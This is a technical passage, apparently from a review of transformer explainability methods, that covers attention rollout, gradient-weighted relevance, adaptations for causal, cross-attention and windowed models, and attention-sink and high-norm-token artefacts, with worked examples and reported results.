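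A backward pass needs the states from the forward pass, so it uses more memory than a prediction. Checkpointing reduces this by storing only some of the states and recomputing the rest, which takes a second forward pass. LRP then needs memory in proportion to the square root of the number of layers, according to a table by Achtibat and colleagues. (They write "logarithmic" in the text, but the square root is the usual figure for this technique.) Masking one token at a time needs no stored states but takes one forward pass per token, or 196 for the patches of ViT-Base.

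### Gradient-skipping propagation

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, introduced a method called GradSkip that returns to something close to rollout. It gives each patch a starting relevance based on the size of its final state times the gradient, and then passes this down with

$$R^{(\ell-1)} = \left(\beta_\ell\,W^{(\ell)} + (1-\beta_\ell)\,I\right)^{\top} R^{(\ell)}.$$

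Here $W^{(\ell)}$ is a weighted average of the heads, adjusted for the size of each patch's vector and scaled so that its rows sum to 1. Heads get more weight if they attend to positions with large gradients and concentrate their attention on a few patches. The attention path's share, $\beta_\ell$, is computed from each layer's gradients and states. The formula is a rollout step with a measured residual weight of $1-\beta_\ell$, and it conserves relevance for the same reason that rollout scores sum to 1. But it does not pass relevance through the MLPs or the value projections, and since it uses only magnitudes, it cannot show evidence against a class.

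Some of the published formulas don't behave as described. GradSkip computes $\beta_\ell$ by comparing a block's output with its input, each weighted by the gradient. Buratti and colleagues say that a block that changes its input little will send most of its relevance through the residual connection. But the block's output already includes its input, so if the block adds nothing, the two are equal and $\beta_\ell$ is one half, as in standard rollout.

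The starting relevance is also a problem in a classifier that reads only the CLS token, because the final patch states have zero gradient and the formula divides zero by zero. An implementation has to take the states from an earlier point.

GradSkip needs about 69 billion operations per map on ViT-Base. AttnLRP and the rules of Ali and colleagues need about 67 billion each, Chefer and colleagues' first method 378 billion, and RISE, which uses many random masks, 141,000 billion. GradSkip must also store the attention matrices of all heads, which take about 22 megabytes for a standard-size image in ViT-Base.

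Buratti and colleagues tested methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, filling masked areas with the mean colour and rating each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score. GradSkip scored .45. MUTEX, which builds masks from attention matrices and needs 14 times as many operations, scored .43. Chefer and colleagues' method and AttnLRP both scored .29, and Ali and colleagues' rules scored .26.

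GradSkip's lead over MUTEX depends on a threshold that removes heads with weak gradients. Without the threshold, GradSkip's score falls from .45 to .37. Buratti and colleagues chose the threshold on the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test images, so .45 is probably somewhat too high.

AttnLRP's low score is harder to explain. It scored more than twice as high as GAE in Achtibat and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of model, but here it only matches the older method of Chefer and colleagues. The two tests measure different things, but that hardly seems enough to explain such a large change. Using the ε-rule in the linear layers would produce a drop of this kind, although Buratti and colleagues say they tuned every method. Running AttnLRP with each rule on their images would show whether that is the reason.

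## Adapting the maps to language models, cross-attention and windowed attention

Rollout as described so far fits ViT-Base, where every position can attend to every other, all layers have the same tokens, and the classifier uses a single CLS token. Language models, object detectors and many newer image models differ in at least one of these respects, so standard rollout can give a misleading map or fail outright.

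### Why the first token collects the scores

A causal language model predicts the next token from the text so far, so each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. The first position can attend only to itself, but every later position can attend to it, so over many layers the rollout scores shift towards the start of the text.

Two tokens are enough to show this. Suppose the second position attends equally to both tokens in every layer. With a residual weight of one half,

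$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ .25 & .75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each layer multiplies the second token's share of its own row by .75. After 12 layers that share is $.75^{12}$, or about .03, and the first token's is .97, even though the second token attends equally to both at every layer. If a third token also spreads its attention evenly, its row after 12 layers is (.94, .05, .01). A residual weight of 0.8, close to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, slows this decline. With two tokens, the second token's share after 12 layers is then $.9^{12}$, or .28.

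Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that weight shifts to the first token even when attention is uneven. In a model without residual connections whose trained weights stay within bounds, the product of the causal attention matrices approaches one with all its weight on the first token as the number of layers grows. Softmax never sets a permitted weight to exactly zero, so every layer passes some content from the first token to later ones, and the causal mask prevents any from passing back.

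Part of this bias seems to be real. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item in a list, using training data that favoured no position. They then put identical items at two positions and varied which one was correct. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly.

Many language models counteract the drain by reducing attention to more distant tokens. If the score before the softmax falls by $m$ for each token of distance, Wu and colleagues show that the product of the attention maps over $L$ layers peaks about $(L-1)/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. With $m = 1$, the peak is about 6 tokens back after 12 layers and 20 after 36. The combined map may therefore favor more distant tokens even when every layer attends most to the nearest ones.

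Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with the measured influence of each position in trained language models, and found that the measured influence did not collapse onto the first token. Its profile was often U-shaped, higher at both ends of the text than in the middle. Rollout without a residual connection does collapse onto the first token, and giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half hardly helps in deep models. For the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B, both versions were 0.60 from the measured profile, on a scale where moving all the weight from one end of the text to the other counts as 1. Estimating the residual weight for each layer reduced the distance to 0.12.

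The two-token case shows why the estimate matters so much in deep models. If attention has a share of $\lambda_\ell = 1-\alpha_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, the second token keeps

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_\ell}{2}\right)$$

of its own row. With any fixed $\lambda$ above zero, this shrinks towards zero as layers are added. It stays above zero at unlimited depth only if the attention shares add up to a finite total, and Herasimchyk and colleagues prove the same for longer texts under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues.

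Their estimate of the residual weight also improves on simply comparing the length of the old content $z$ with that of the attention output $a$. With $z' = z + a$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert z'\rVert + \lVert z\rVert - \lVert a\rVert}{2\lVert z'\rVert}.$$

Suppose $z$ has length 10 and $a$ has length 2. If $a$ points the same way as $z$, $\alpha$ is 0.83, as with the simple ratio. If $a$ points the opposite way, it only shrinks the old content, so $\alpha$ is 1.

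### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods only on models without a causal mask. They warned that in a decoder (a model, or part of one, that generates text token by token) both rollout and attention flow would favour the initial tokens. They advised first normalizing by each position's receptive field, the set of tokens it can read from, but gave no formula.

Metzger and colleagues proposed a correction for attention flow, which scores a token by the maximum flow that the attention weights could carry from it. They require every token to score $c$ if every permitted connection has the same capacity $c$. Suppose we read the flow at position 5 of a model with at least two layers. Content can leave the first token along five connections, the second along four, and so on, so the uncorrected flows are $5c, 4c, 3c, 2c$ and $c$. Dividing token $m$'s flow by $n-m$, where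 $n$ is the position of the token being predicted (here 6), gives each token a score of $c$.

The formula in the paper, $1 + (O-(n-m)) - m$ with $O$ for the output tokens, does not do this because the two $m$'s cancel. It divides every token's flow by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is probably a misprint, but Metzger and colleagues also report that the first token dominated in GPT-2 and in the chatbot DialoGPT whatever the input was. For DialoGPT, they suggest that training on short Reddit conversations may have made the first token useful. An uncorrected positional bias would be a simpler explanation.

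Even with $n-m$, the correction is only approximate, because real capacities can't all be equal. The first position attends only to itself, while the hundredth divides its attention among a hundred tokens.

For rollout, one can divide each score by a baseline computed for the same number of tokens and layers, with attention spread evenly over the permitted positions. In the three-token example, the second token's baseline in the last row is .05, so a score of .10 would be twice the score expected from position alone. Averaging the rollout maps of many texts of the same length gives a more realistic baseline, because it includes the model's tendency to attend to near or far tokens. Baselines close to zero make the ratios unstable, so it is safer to show the original scores as well.

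Results from Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that such a baseline would account for much of a typical map. They studied five models that lower attention by a fixed amount per token of distance. They removed the text's content from the attention scores and kept only the causal mask, the distance penalty and the estimated residual weights. The resulting profile still came within 0.02 to 0.15 of the measured average influence in all five models.

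But if a model really does rely on the beginning of a text, dividing by a baseline will hide that. The corrected map shows which tokens stand out relative to others in the same position, and these may not be the tokens that mattered most.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, object more generally that rollout shows only internal routing and does not measure a token's influence on the prediction. This objection applies especially to the first token, which is often an attention sink, meaning it receives large attention weights regardless of its content. Rollout counts all of that attention, even if the token's value vectors are small.

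### Trials on generative models

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, tried rollout on two generative models, GPT-J for text and MAGMA for images with text, each with about 6 billion weights. Their method, AtMan, weakens the attention to one token throughout the model and measures how much worse the model then predicts the answer. For images, it also weakens the attention to similar tokens, since an object usually covers several patches.

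One method for getting a rollout map for a particular answer is to append the answer to the prompt and combine only the attention from the answer's positions. Taken literally, this reads the map one position too late, because the model predicts token $n$ from the state at position $n-1$. For a one-word answer, the relevant row is that of the last token in the prompt.

The text experiments used SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers people have marked in a paragraph, and the image experiments used OpenImages, with outlines of the objects. In the results, "average precision" is the share of a map's total score that falls on the marked tokens.

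| | Rollout | AtMan | Perfectly even map (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 23.1 | 73.7 | 2 |
| OpenImages | 43.6 | 65.5 | 56 |

The last column follows from the size of the marked areas, which average 3.4 of about 153 tokens in SQuAD and 56% of the image in OpenImages. Rollout found the answers in text much better than an even map would, though far less well than AtMan. On images, it did worse than an even map.

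The image maps had large artefacts at the last two patches. Removing the last patch raised the scores but left a hole in the map. Deiseroth and colleagues suspect that the causal mask caused the artefacts, but the drain described above would favour the first patch. Something else must have contributed, perhaps unusually strong attention to those two positions.

These models are several years old, and agreement with human markings measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The low image score is still a reason to compare a vision-language model's rollout map with a uniform one before interpreting it.

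Models such as MAGMA pass an image through a separate vision encoder and feed the resulting image tokens into the language model alongside the text. Rollout in the language model traces content back only to these tokens, each of which may already contain content from other parts of the image. If the encoder is itself a transformer, multiplying the language model's scores for the image tokens by the encoder's rollout gives scores for the image patches.

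More recent work adapts rollout to these models. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025), which aims to outline objects in a video from a written description, changes the normalization to suit visual tokens. It also weights each head by its strongest attention to any visual token, averaged over positions. This reduces the influence of heads that attend mostly to text, but it gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to visual tokens even if they have little effect on the answer.

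### Cross-attention between two sets of tokens

In cross-attention, tokens in one set attend to tokens in another. DETR, an object detector, has an encoder in which image regions attend to each other, and a decoder that starts with a fixed set of tokens called object queries, each of which can end up describing one object. In every decoder layer, the queries attend first to each other and then to the encoder's output. The queries' attention to the image forms a table with one row per query and one column per image region, which does not fit into an ordinary rollout product.

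*Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* extends GAE, the gradient-weighted method, to such models by keeping four relevance matrices. With $e$ for encoder tokens and $d$ for decoder tokens, they are:

- $R^{ee}$ and $R^{dd}$, which record what each set has taken in from itself. Both start as the identity, because each token at first contains only its own content.
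- $R^{de}$ and $R^{ed}$, which record what each set has taken in from the other. Both start at zero.

In DETR, the encoder never reads from the decoder, so $R^{ed}$ stays at zero. The other three change as follows, where $\bar{A}$ is always the current layer's gradient-weighted attention:

1. In each encoder layer, $R^{ee} \leftarrow R^{ee} + \bar{A}R^{ee}$, as in ordinary GAE.
2. In each self-attention step of the decoder, $R^{dd} \leftarrow R^{dd} + \bar{A}R^{dd}$ and $R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + \bar{A}R^{de}$. The second update is needed because a query that reads from another query also takes in whatever that query has learned about the image.
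3. In each cross-attention step, $R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + (\tilde{R}^{dd})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\tilde{R}^{ee}$.
4. To explain the object found by query $j$, read row $j$ of $R^{de}$.

The tilde denotes a normalization that subtracts the identity from a matrix, scales each row of the result to sum to 1, and adds the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and the content mixed in from other tokens.

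Suppose there are two image regions, and the first has taken in equal relevance from both while the second has taken in relevance only from itself. A single query, with no self-attention to account for, then reads the regions with gradient-weighted attention of (.3, .1). Step 3 gives

$$(.3,\ .1)\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & .5 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = (.45,\ .35).$$

The query attended three times as strongly to the first region as to the second, but the second region scores almost as high because the first already contained some of the second's content.

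The transpose in step 3 is less natural. Cross-attention adds content directly to the query that attends to it, so $\bar{A}\,\tilde{R}^{ee}$ would be enough to trace that content. The transposed factor also assigns query $j$ relevance for regions attended to by other queries that had earlier received content from $j$. Row $j$ therefore combines the regions that query $j$'s content came from with regions where $j$ may have influenced other queries' attention.

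Models in which both sets attend to each other also need the fourth matrix. The question-answering model LXMERT, for example, has cross-attention between words and image regions in both directions. A word can therefore receive content from another word through the image, and the additional rule $R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}$, with $t$ for text and $i$ for image, accounts for this. The CLS token belongs to the text, so its row in $R^{tt}$ gives the map over words and its row in $R^{ti}$ gives the map over the image.

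Chefer and colleagues tested the DETR maps by turning them into object masks for 5,000 photographs. DETR was trained only to predict boxes around objects, so the masks had to come from the maps. The masks were scored by average precision, which is higher when they agree better with outlines drawn by people.

| | All objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Last layer's raw attention | 5.6 | 6.9 |
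| Chefer and colleagues' earlier relevance method | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| GAE with the rules above | 13.1 | 24.6 |

The scores are low in absolute terms, even with a lenient threshold for overlap. Rollout scored near zero partly because Chefer and colleagues' adapted version used the cross-attention of only the last decoder layer. For LXMERT, they instead deleted image regions, starting with the lowest-ranked, and accuracy held up well even with more than 80% removed. This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with outlines, although the model can answer some questions from the text alone.

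A more complete rollout puts all tokens into one list, with the encoder's first. Each cross-attention step with attention matrix $C$ then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ (1-\alpha)\,C & \alpha I \end{pmatrix},$$

and self-attention steps change only the block of the tokens involved. All matrices are square and their rows sum to 1, so ordinary multiplication works. This would have been a fairer baseline for DETR. Metzger and colleagues do something similar for attention flow, connecting the encoder's final nodes to every layer of the decoder and solving the whole graph at once.

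### Windows and merged patches

Some language models let each position read only the most recent $w$ tokens. This adds zeros to the attention matrix but doesn't change its size, so rollout needs no adaptation. Content can move at most $w-1$ positions per layer. With a window of 128, content from the first of 1,000 tokens needs at least eight layers to reach the last. Wu and colleagues prove that the scores still eventually concentrate on the first token, but more slowly.

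Windowed image models are harder to handle. Swin, a widely used family of these models, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 4 by 4 pixel patches, giving a grid of 56 by 56 tokens. It computes attention separately within windows of 7 by 7 tokens, and every second layer shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders. After each of the first three stages, the model merges every two by two block of tokens into one, so the grid shrinks to 28, then 14, then 7 tokens per side.

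A layer in the first stage therefore produces 64 small matrices per head, each with 49 rows and columns, where rollout expects one matrix with 3,136. The number of tokens also changes between stages. A rollout for such a model can proceed as follows:

1. Average the heads and copy each window's weights into a large matrix for all tokens of the stage, with zeros between tokens in different windows. In shifted layers, undo the shift first, or the weights will end up at the wrong positions.
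2. Mix each large matrix with the identity as usual.
3. For every merge, insert a matrix with one row per new token and a weight of 1/4 for each of the four old tokens.
4. Multiply everything in order, with the last layer on the left.

A row of four patches shows how this works. The first layer has windows {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The second shifts them, so that patches 2 and 3 share a window while 1 and 4 are alone. The model then merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. With even attention inside each window and a residual weight of one half, the first merged token gets

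$$(.5,\ .5,\ 0,\ 0)\,\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)} = (.47,\ .41,\ .09,\ .03).$$

Without the shift, patches 3 and 4 would score zero. The final map has the resolution of the original patches, though it may show window borders that come from the architecture rather than the image.

The equal weights in step 3 are an assumption, like the equal residual split. Swin concatenates the four vectors and multiplies them by a trained matrix, which may keep more of one patch than of another. Comparing the sizes of the four contributions would give measured weights instead.

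A simpler option is to combine only the last stage's attention maps, as *CanopyFormer* does for a different hierarchical model. In Swin, this leaves 49 scores, each for an area of 32 by 32 pixels. The problem with late-layer attention also returns, because earlier stages have already moved content between those areas.

### Models that pool patches instead of using a CLS token

Swin has no CLS token. It averages the final states of its 49 tokens and passes the result to the classifier, so no single row of the rollout matrix $R$ explains the output. The equivalent map is the average of all rows:

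$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i.$$

If a model pools with an attention layer, the weights of that layer should replace the equal weights $1/n$.

Averaging tends to make the map flatter. In a model with a CLS token, paths without any attention step end at CLS, which the heatmap doesn't include. In a pooled model, each of these paths ends at its own patch, so together they add the same amount to every patch, regardless of the image. With $L = 12$ layers of equal size and a residual weight of $\alpha = 0.9$, this uniform background makes up 28% of the total. Subtracting $\alpha^L/n$ from every score, where $n$ is the number of patches, removes it without changing the ranking.

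Average pooling also makes it easy to bring in the class. If a linear classifier follows directly, the score of class $c$ is

$$y_c = b_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_c \cdot z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the final state of token $i$, $w_c$ holds the trained weights for the class and $b_c$ is a constant. Each token's contribution to the score is therefore known exactly, and can replace the equal weight on its row of $R$. The resulting map changes with the class and can show negative evidence, without a backward pass. Only the final step is exact, however. Below it, the map still relies on rollout to trace the content of each token back to the patches.

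## Recognizing maps that lose detail or light up empty background

A correctly computed rollout map can still be uninformative. In a deep model, the rows of the rollout matrix can become almost identical, so the map hardly depends on the position it should explain. A map can also give large scores to a few patches of empty background, such as sky or wall.

### How the rows become alike

The loss of detail is easiest to calculate for even attention. If every position attends equally to all $n$ tokens, every attention matrix is the same matrix $U$, with $1/n$ in each entry. Multiplying $U$ by itself gives $U$ again, so the product over $L$ layers is

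$$R = \left(\alpha I + (1-\alpha)U\right)^L = \alpha^L I + (1-\alpha^L)\,U.$$

The rows differ only in the first term, which gives each position an extra weight of $\alpha^L$ on its own token. For 12 layers and a residual weight of $\alpha = 0.5$, this extra weight is 1/4096. With 197 tokens, a patch then scores only 5% higher in its own row than any other token. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the extra weight is 0.28, and the patch scores nearly 80 times as high as any other token.

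The Dobrushin coefficient measures how much the rows of any such matrix $P$ still differ. It is half the largest L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between two rows:

$$\kappa(P) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|.$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if two rows give weight to no token in common. For even attention, it equals $\alpha^L$. In the three-token example used to explain rollout, the rows for $a$ and $b$ are (.06, .66, .28) and (.08, .14, .78). They differ more than any other pair, so the coefficient is half the sum of their absolute differences, (.02 + .52 + .50)/2 = .52.

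The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. Both layers in the example have a coefficient of .8, which gives a limit of .64. For standard rollout, Biccari and colleagues derive the limit

$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1+\kappa(A^{(\ell)})}{2}.$$

If different positions attend to very different tokens, this limit falls slowly. With $\kappa(A^{(\ell)}) = .9$ in all 12 layers, the limit is still .54. Depth alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the rows become alike, so it is worth measuring the coefficient for the model being studied.

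When positions do attend alike, the upper layers lose their influence on the map. Suppose that all positions in layer $\ell$ have the same attention row $a_\ell$, which may be uneven. Each multiplication then keeps a share $\alpha$ of the current row and replaces the rest with $a_\ell$. Row $i$ of the finished product is

$$R_i = \alpha^L e_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha^{\ell-1}a_\ell,$$

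where $e_i$ has a 1 at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the first layer supplies half of the map and the second a quarter, while the last of 12 layers supplies 1/4096. The map then says almost nothing about what the CLS token attended to just before the classification.

### Measurements in trained models

Biccari and colleagues measured the coefficient in their age-prediction transformers, where each of 72 metabolic and clinical variables is a token. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers on data from 12,744 people, three times per depth with different random starts, and averaged the rollout matrices over everyone in the test set. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in age that the model explains. The last column shows what evenly spread attention would give, and is simple arithmetic rather than a result from the paper.

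| Layers | $R^2$ | Dobrushin coefficient | $2^{-L}$ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .694 | .17 | .125 |
| 7 | .687 | .012 | .0078 |
| 11 | .692 | .00076 | .00049 |
| 15 | .686 | .000054 | .000031 |
| 20 | .689 | .0000015 | .00000095 |

Accuracy stayed about the same while the differences between rows almost vanished. Across all nine depths that Biccari and colleagues tested, the coefficient was 1.4 to 1.8 times $2^{-L}$. From 3 to 20 layers it fell by a factor of about 113,000, close to the 131,000 expected if it halved at each of the 17 added layers. Most of the contraction therefore seems to come from the fixed residual weight and fairly even attention rather than from anything specific the models learned. Measuring the coefficient in untrained models would test this, but they report it only for trained ones.

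Their averaging over people may also exaggerate the loss of detail. The coefficient of an averaged matrix can be lower than the average coefficient of the individual matrices, but not higher, so one person's map may retain more detail.

The stable accuracy does not show whether the states inside the model also became alike. These models average the final states of all 72 positions before predicting an age, so they could predict well even if every position held the same content.

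### Uneven scores without evidence of relevance

A small coefficient means that every row is close to the average row, $v$. Biccari and colleagues prove that the L1 distance between any row and $v$ is less than $2\kappa(R)$. They call $v$ the propagation profile and rank the variables by it.

The coefficient does not measure the shape of this profile. It is zero if every row spreads its weight evenly, and also if every row puts all its weight on the first token. A map can therefore have strong highlights even if it would be the same for every position.

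The trained models had uneven profiles. Their L1 distance from an even profile was .13 to .16, compared with about .018 for randomly initialized models. The trained and random profiles were also about .15 apart, so about 7% of the weight lay on different variables.

In the random models, the distance from an even profile was the same at 11 layers and at 20, to five decimal places. This fits the calculation above, in which layers added at the top hardly change the profile.

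Training evidently changes which variables receive weight, but this doesn't show that the highly ranked variables matter to the prediction. On the metabolic data, the full rankings from rollout and from the gradient-based method were almost uncorrelated at every depth, although their top six variables overlapped by 50% to 78% on average. On a second, synthetic dataset with 18 variables, the full rankings agreed moderately at several depths.

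The rollout rankings were fairly reproducible, with correlations of about .65 to .80 between training runs, but a model can consistently attend to a variable without relying on it much. Albumin and LDL cholesterol ranked highly in one 11-layer model, and both have known links to health, but Biccari and colleagues treat this only as a plausibility check. They say establishing relevance would take experiments that intervene on the variables.

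### Why background patches attract attention

In vision transformers, some of the strongest highlights fall on nearly empty patches. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these highlights to tokens whose vectors are roughly ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens had a length above 150, while most stayed below 100. These outliers stood out from around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of the training.

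High-norm tokens formed mainly where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a uniform background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information they contained. The classifiers identified an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8%. They recognized the type of an aircraft with 79.1% accuracy from a high-norm token and 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model discards the content of a redundant patch and reuses its token to store information about the whole image.

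Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a mechanism behind this in OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In its ViT-B/16 version, fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6 were consistently very active at the high-norm patches. By changing where such neurons were active, they could move the high-norm tokens to any position, and the CLS token's attention moved with them. A bright patch of this kind therefore marks where the model stores information and is weak evidence about what the patch shows.

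In the replication study *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed most of the results for the largest DINOv2 model but found the pattern less uniform in other models. In DINOv2-L, the next largest, some patches attracted very strong attention without having unusually long vectors (high norms). High-norm tokens also appeared in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large model size in DINOv2. In Swin, these tokens formed coherent regions instead of isolated spots, so the explanation based on empty background may not apply there.

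Such patches are attention sinks, like the first token in many language models, but sinks don't all do the same thing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two kinds:

- Some sinks let a head do nothing. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to add can put its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero.
- Broadcast sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same content to many positions at once.

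Both kinds of attention sink, do-nothing and broadcast, produce the same bright column in an attention matrix. In the largest DINOv2 model, do-nothing sinks were concentrated in early and middle layers and broadcast sinks in deeper ones. Zeroing a do-nothing sink's value vector hardly affected the final patch states, as expected if the sink contributes almost nothing.

### How a sink's weight passes through the product

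A patch that is bright in a late layer can have a different brightness in the finished rollout map. Suppose that in layers 7 to 12 of ViT-Base, every position gives 30% of its attention to one background patch and spreads the other 70% evenly over all 197 positions. In layers 1 to 6, every position spreads all its attention evenly. The table compares the background patch's score with an ordinary patch's score.

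| Map | Background patch relative to an ordinary patch |
|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 85 times as high |
| Rollout, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.9 times |
| Rollout, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 14 times |
| Rollout, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 24 times |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the upper six layers put about 30% of the weight on the background patch. The lower six pass most of that weight to the tokens the patch attended to, and only 1/64 of it stays with the patch through the residual connections. This is partly correct if the patch is a broadcast sink, because its content came from the rest of the image. If it is a do-nothing sink, the entire 30% is spurious, and rollout spreads it over the image, where it is hard to notice.

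A residual weight near the values measured in language models would preserve more differences between rows, but it would also make this artefact brighter. If the sink is present in every layer, the patch scores 85 times as high as the others for any value of $\alpha$.

The weight can also build up. Let $q$ be the attention that other positions give the sink and $p$ the attention that the sink gives itself. If these stay the same in every layer, the sink's rollout score approaches

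$$\frac{q}{q + 1 - p}$$

as layers are added. With $q = .3$, the score approaches .3 if the sink attends like every other position ($p = .3$). But if the sink keeps 90% of its attention for itself, the score approaches .75, and it already reaches .70 after 12 layers at $\alpha = 0.5$. With $p = 1$ it approaches 1, which is what happens to the first token under a causal mask.

These calculations are for simplified attention. There seem to be no published measurements of how strongly sinks affect the rollout maps of trained vision transformers.

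### Checking a map

Comparing the CLS row with the other rows requires the full rollout matrix. After removing the CLS column and rescaling each row to sum to 1, one can take half the L1 distance between the CLS row and the average row. A value of .01 means that moving 1% of the weight would turn one map into the other. One can also draw the map for an irrelevant corner patch beside the CLS map, on the same colour scale. If the two look the same, the CLS map doesn't show what was special about the position that the classifier reads.

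Averaging the attention maps of a hundred or so unrelated images shows which positions are bright regardless of what the image contains. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot controller, reports an extreme case in which a few cells of the image grid had unusually long position vectors, one with a length of 313 against an average of 22. The tokens at these cells attracted attention without carrying useful content, which made the attention maps unreadable.

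Some regularity is normal, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. The check can also miss high-norm tokens, because their positions change with the background. But in DINOv2 they were more common near the edges, so a bright border in the average map is a warning sign.

One can plot the map layer by layer, drawing the CLS row of $\hat{A}^{(k)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$ for each layer $k$ beside the CLS token's raw attention in that layer. A sink can appear suddenly. In OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues saw the longest patch vectors jump in length after the MLP of layer 6, and strong CLS attention to single patches followed. If the last few plots of the product hardly differ although the raw attention keeps changing, the upper layers have lost their influence on the map.

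High-norm tokens, if there are any, should appear as a separate group of very long vectors in a histogram of vector lengths at the model's output, before the final normalization. The cutoff for flagging them depends on the model. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead flagged the longest 2% of vectors, but that rule always finds "outliers", even in a model like DINOv2-S that has no clear ones.

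DINOv2-L had attention artefacts without long vectors, so it makes sense to check the attention too. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) flags a patch if the CLS token, on average, attends to it more than to itself. The length of a flagged patch's value vector helps to show what kind of sink it is. Fesser and colleagues found a cluster of sinks with value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, which is consistent with heads doing nothing.

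Masking a suspicious patch is a less reliable check. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that other tokens can take over when the original sinks are removed, so an unchanged prediction may mean only that other tokens now hold the same information.

### Remedies and their costs

Changing how the map is calculated is the option that takes the least work. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) noticed that the rollout matrices of different texts looked alike, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens (attention sinks). They split rollout into separate maps for paths with one attention step, two steps and so on. The one-step map put the least weight on the sinks, and that weight grew with the number of steps.

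To test how distinctive the maps were, they trained an image classifier on maps from several language models to recognize which text a map came from, then tested it on maps from another model. For Qwen2-1.5B, it recognized 27.9% of the texts from full rollout maps, 52.6% from one-step maps and 76.5% from three-step maps. The one-step and three-step maps therefore retain more about the text than full rollout maps do, but the experiment doesn't test whether they are faithful. The one-step map is also only an average of raw attention, so it doesn't trace content through intermediate positions.

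Gradient-weighted maps deal with do-nothing sinks more directly because they take the value vectors into account, but they require a backward pass for each class. Broadcast sinks still appear in these maps because their value vectors have ordinary length.

Other remedies change the model. Darcet and colleagues add registers, which are extra trained tokens that don't correspond to any patch and are discarded at the output. The model can store information in them instead of in the patch tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. Four registers increased computation by less than 2% and raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. The main drawback is that someone has to retrain the model from scratch.

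Fesser and colleagues found that registers relocate attention sinks rather than remove them. The registers therefore have to stay in every matrix of a rollout, because weight that passes through a register can still reach the patches it attended to. Only the registers' final scores should be dropped, along with the CLS score. For an image with 196 patches and four registers, each matrix covers 201 positions, including the CLS token.

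Jiang and colleagues use a test-time register to avoid retraining. They add one token that starts as all zeros, find the neurons responsible for the high-norm tokens, and move those neurons' activity from the patches to the new token. OpenCLIP still classified 71.3% of ImageNet images correctly without further training. When they switched the neurons off instead, accuracy fell by about 20%, so the model needs to store this activity somewhere. The method takes some work for each new model, and their main tests cover only OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

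They also compared last-layer attention maps with outlines drawn by people. "Overlap" is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over object and background.

| Model | Overlap | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| DINOv2 with a test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 |
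| OpenCLIP with a test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 |

Registers make the maps look cleaner, but the measured results are mixed. Trained registers improved one measure and worsened the other, as did the test-time register in OpenCLIP. Both measures test plausibility, and neither involves rollout.

An attention map can become cleaner without the model working differently. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that in models that answer questions about images using full attention, removing a sink on the image moved its attention to a sink in the text rather than to the relevant object. The map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same.

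## Checking that a map depends on the class and on what the model learned

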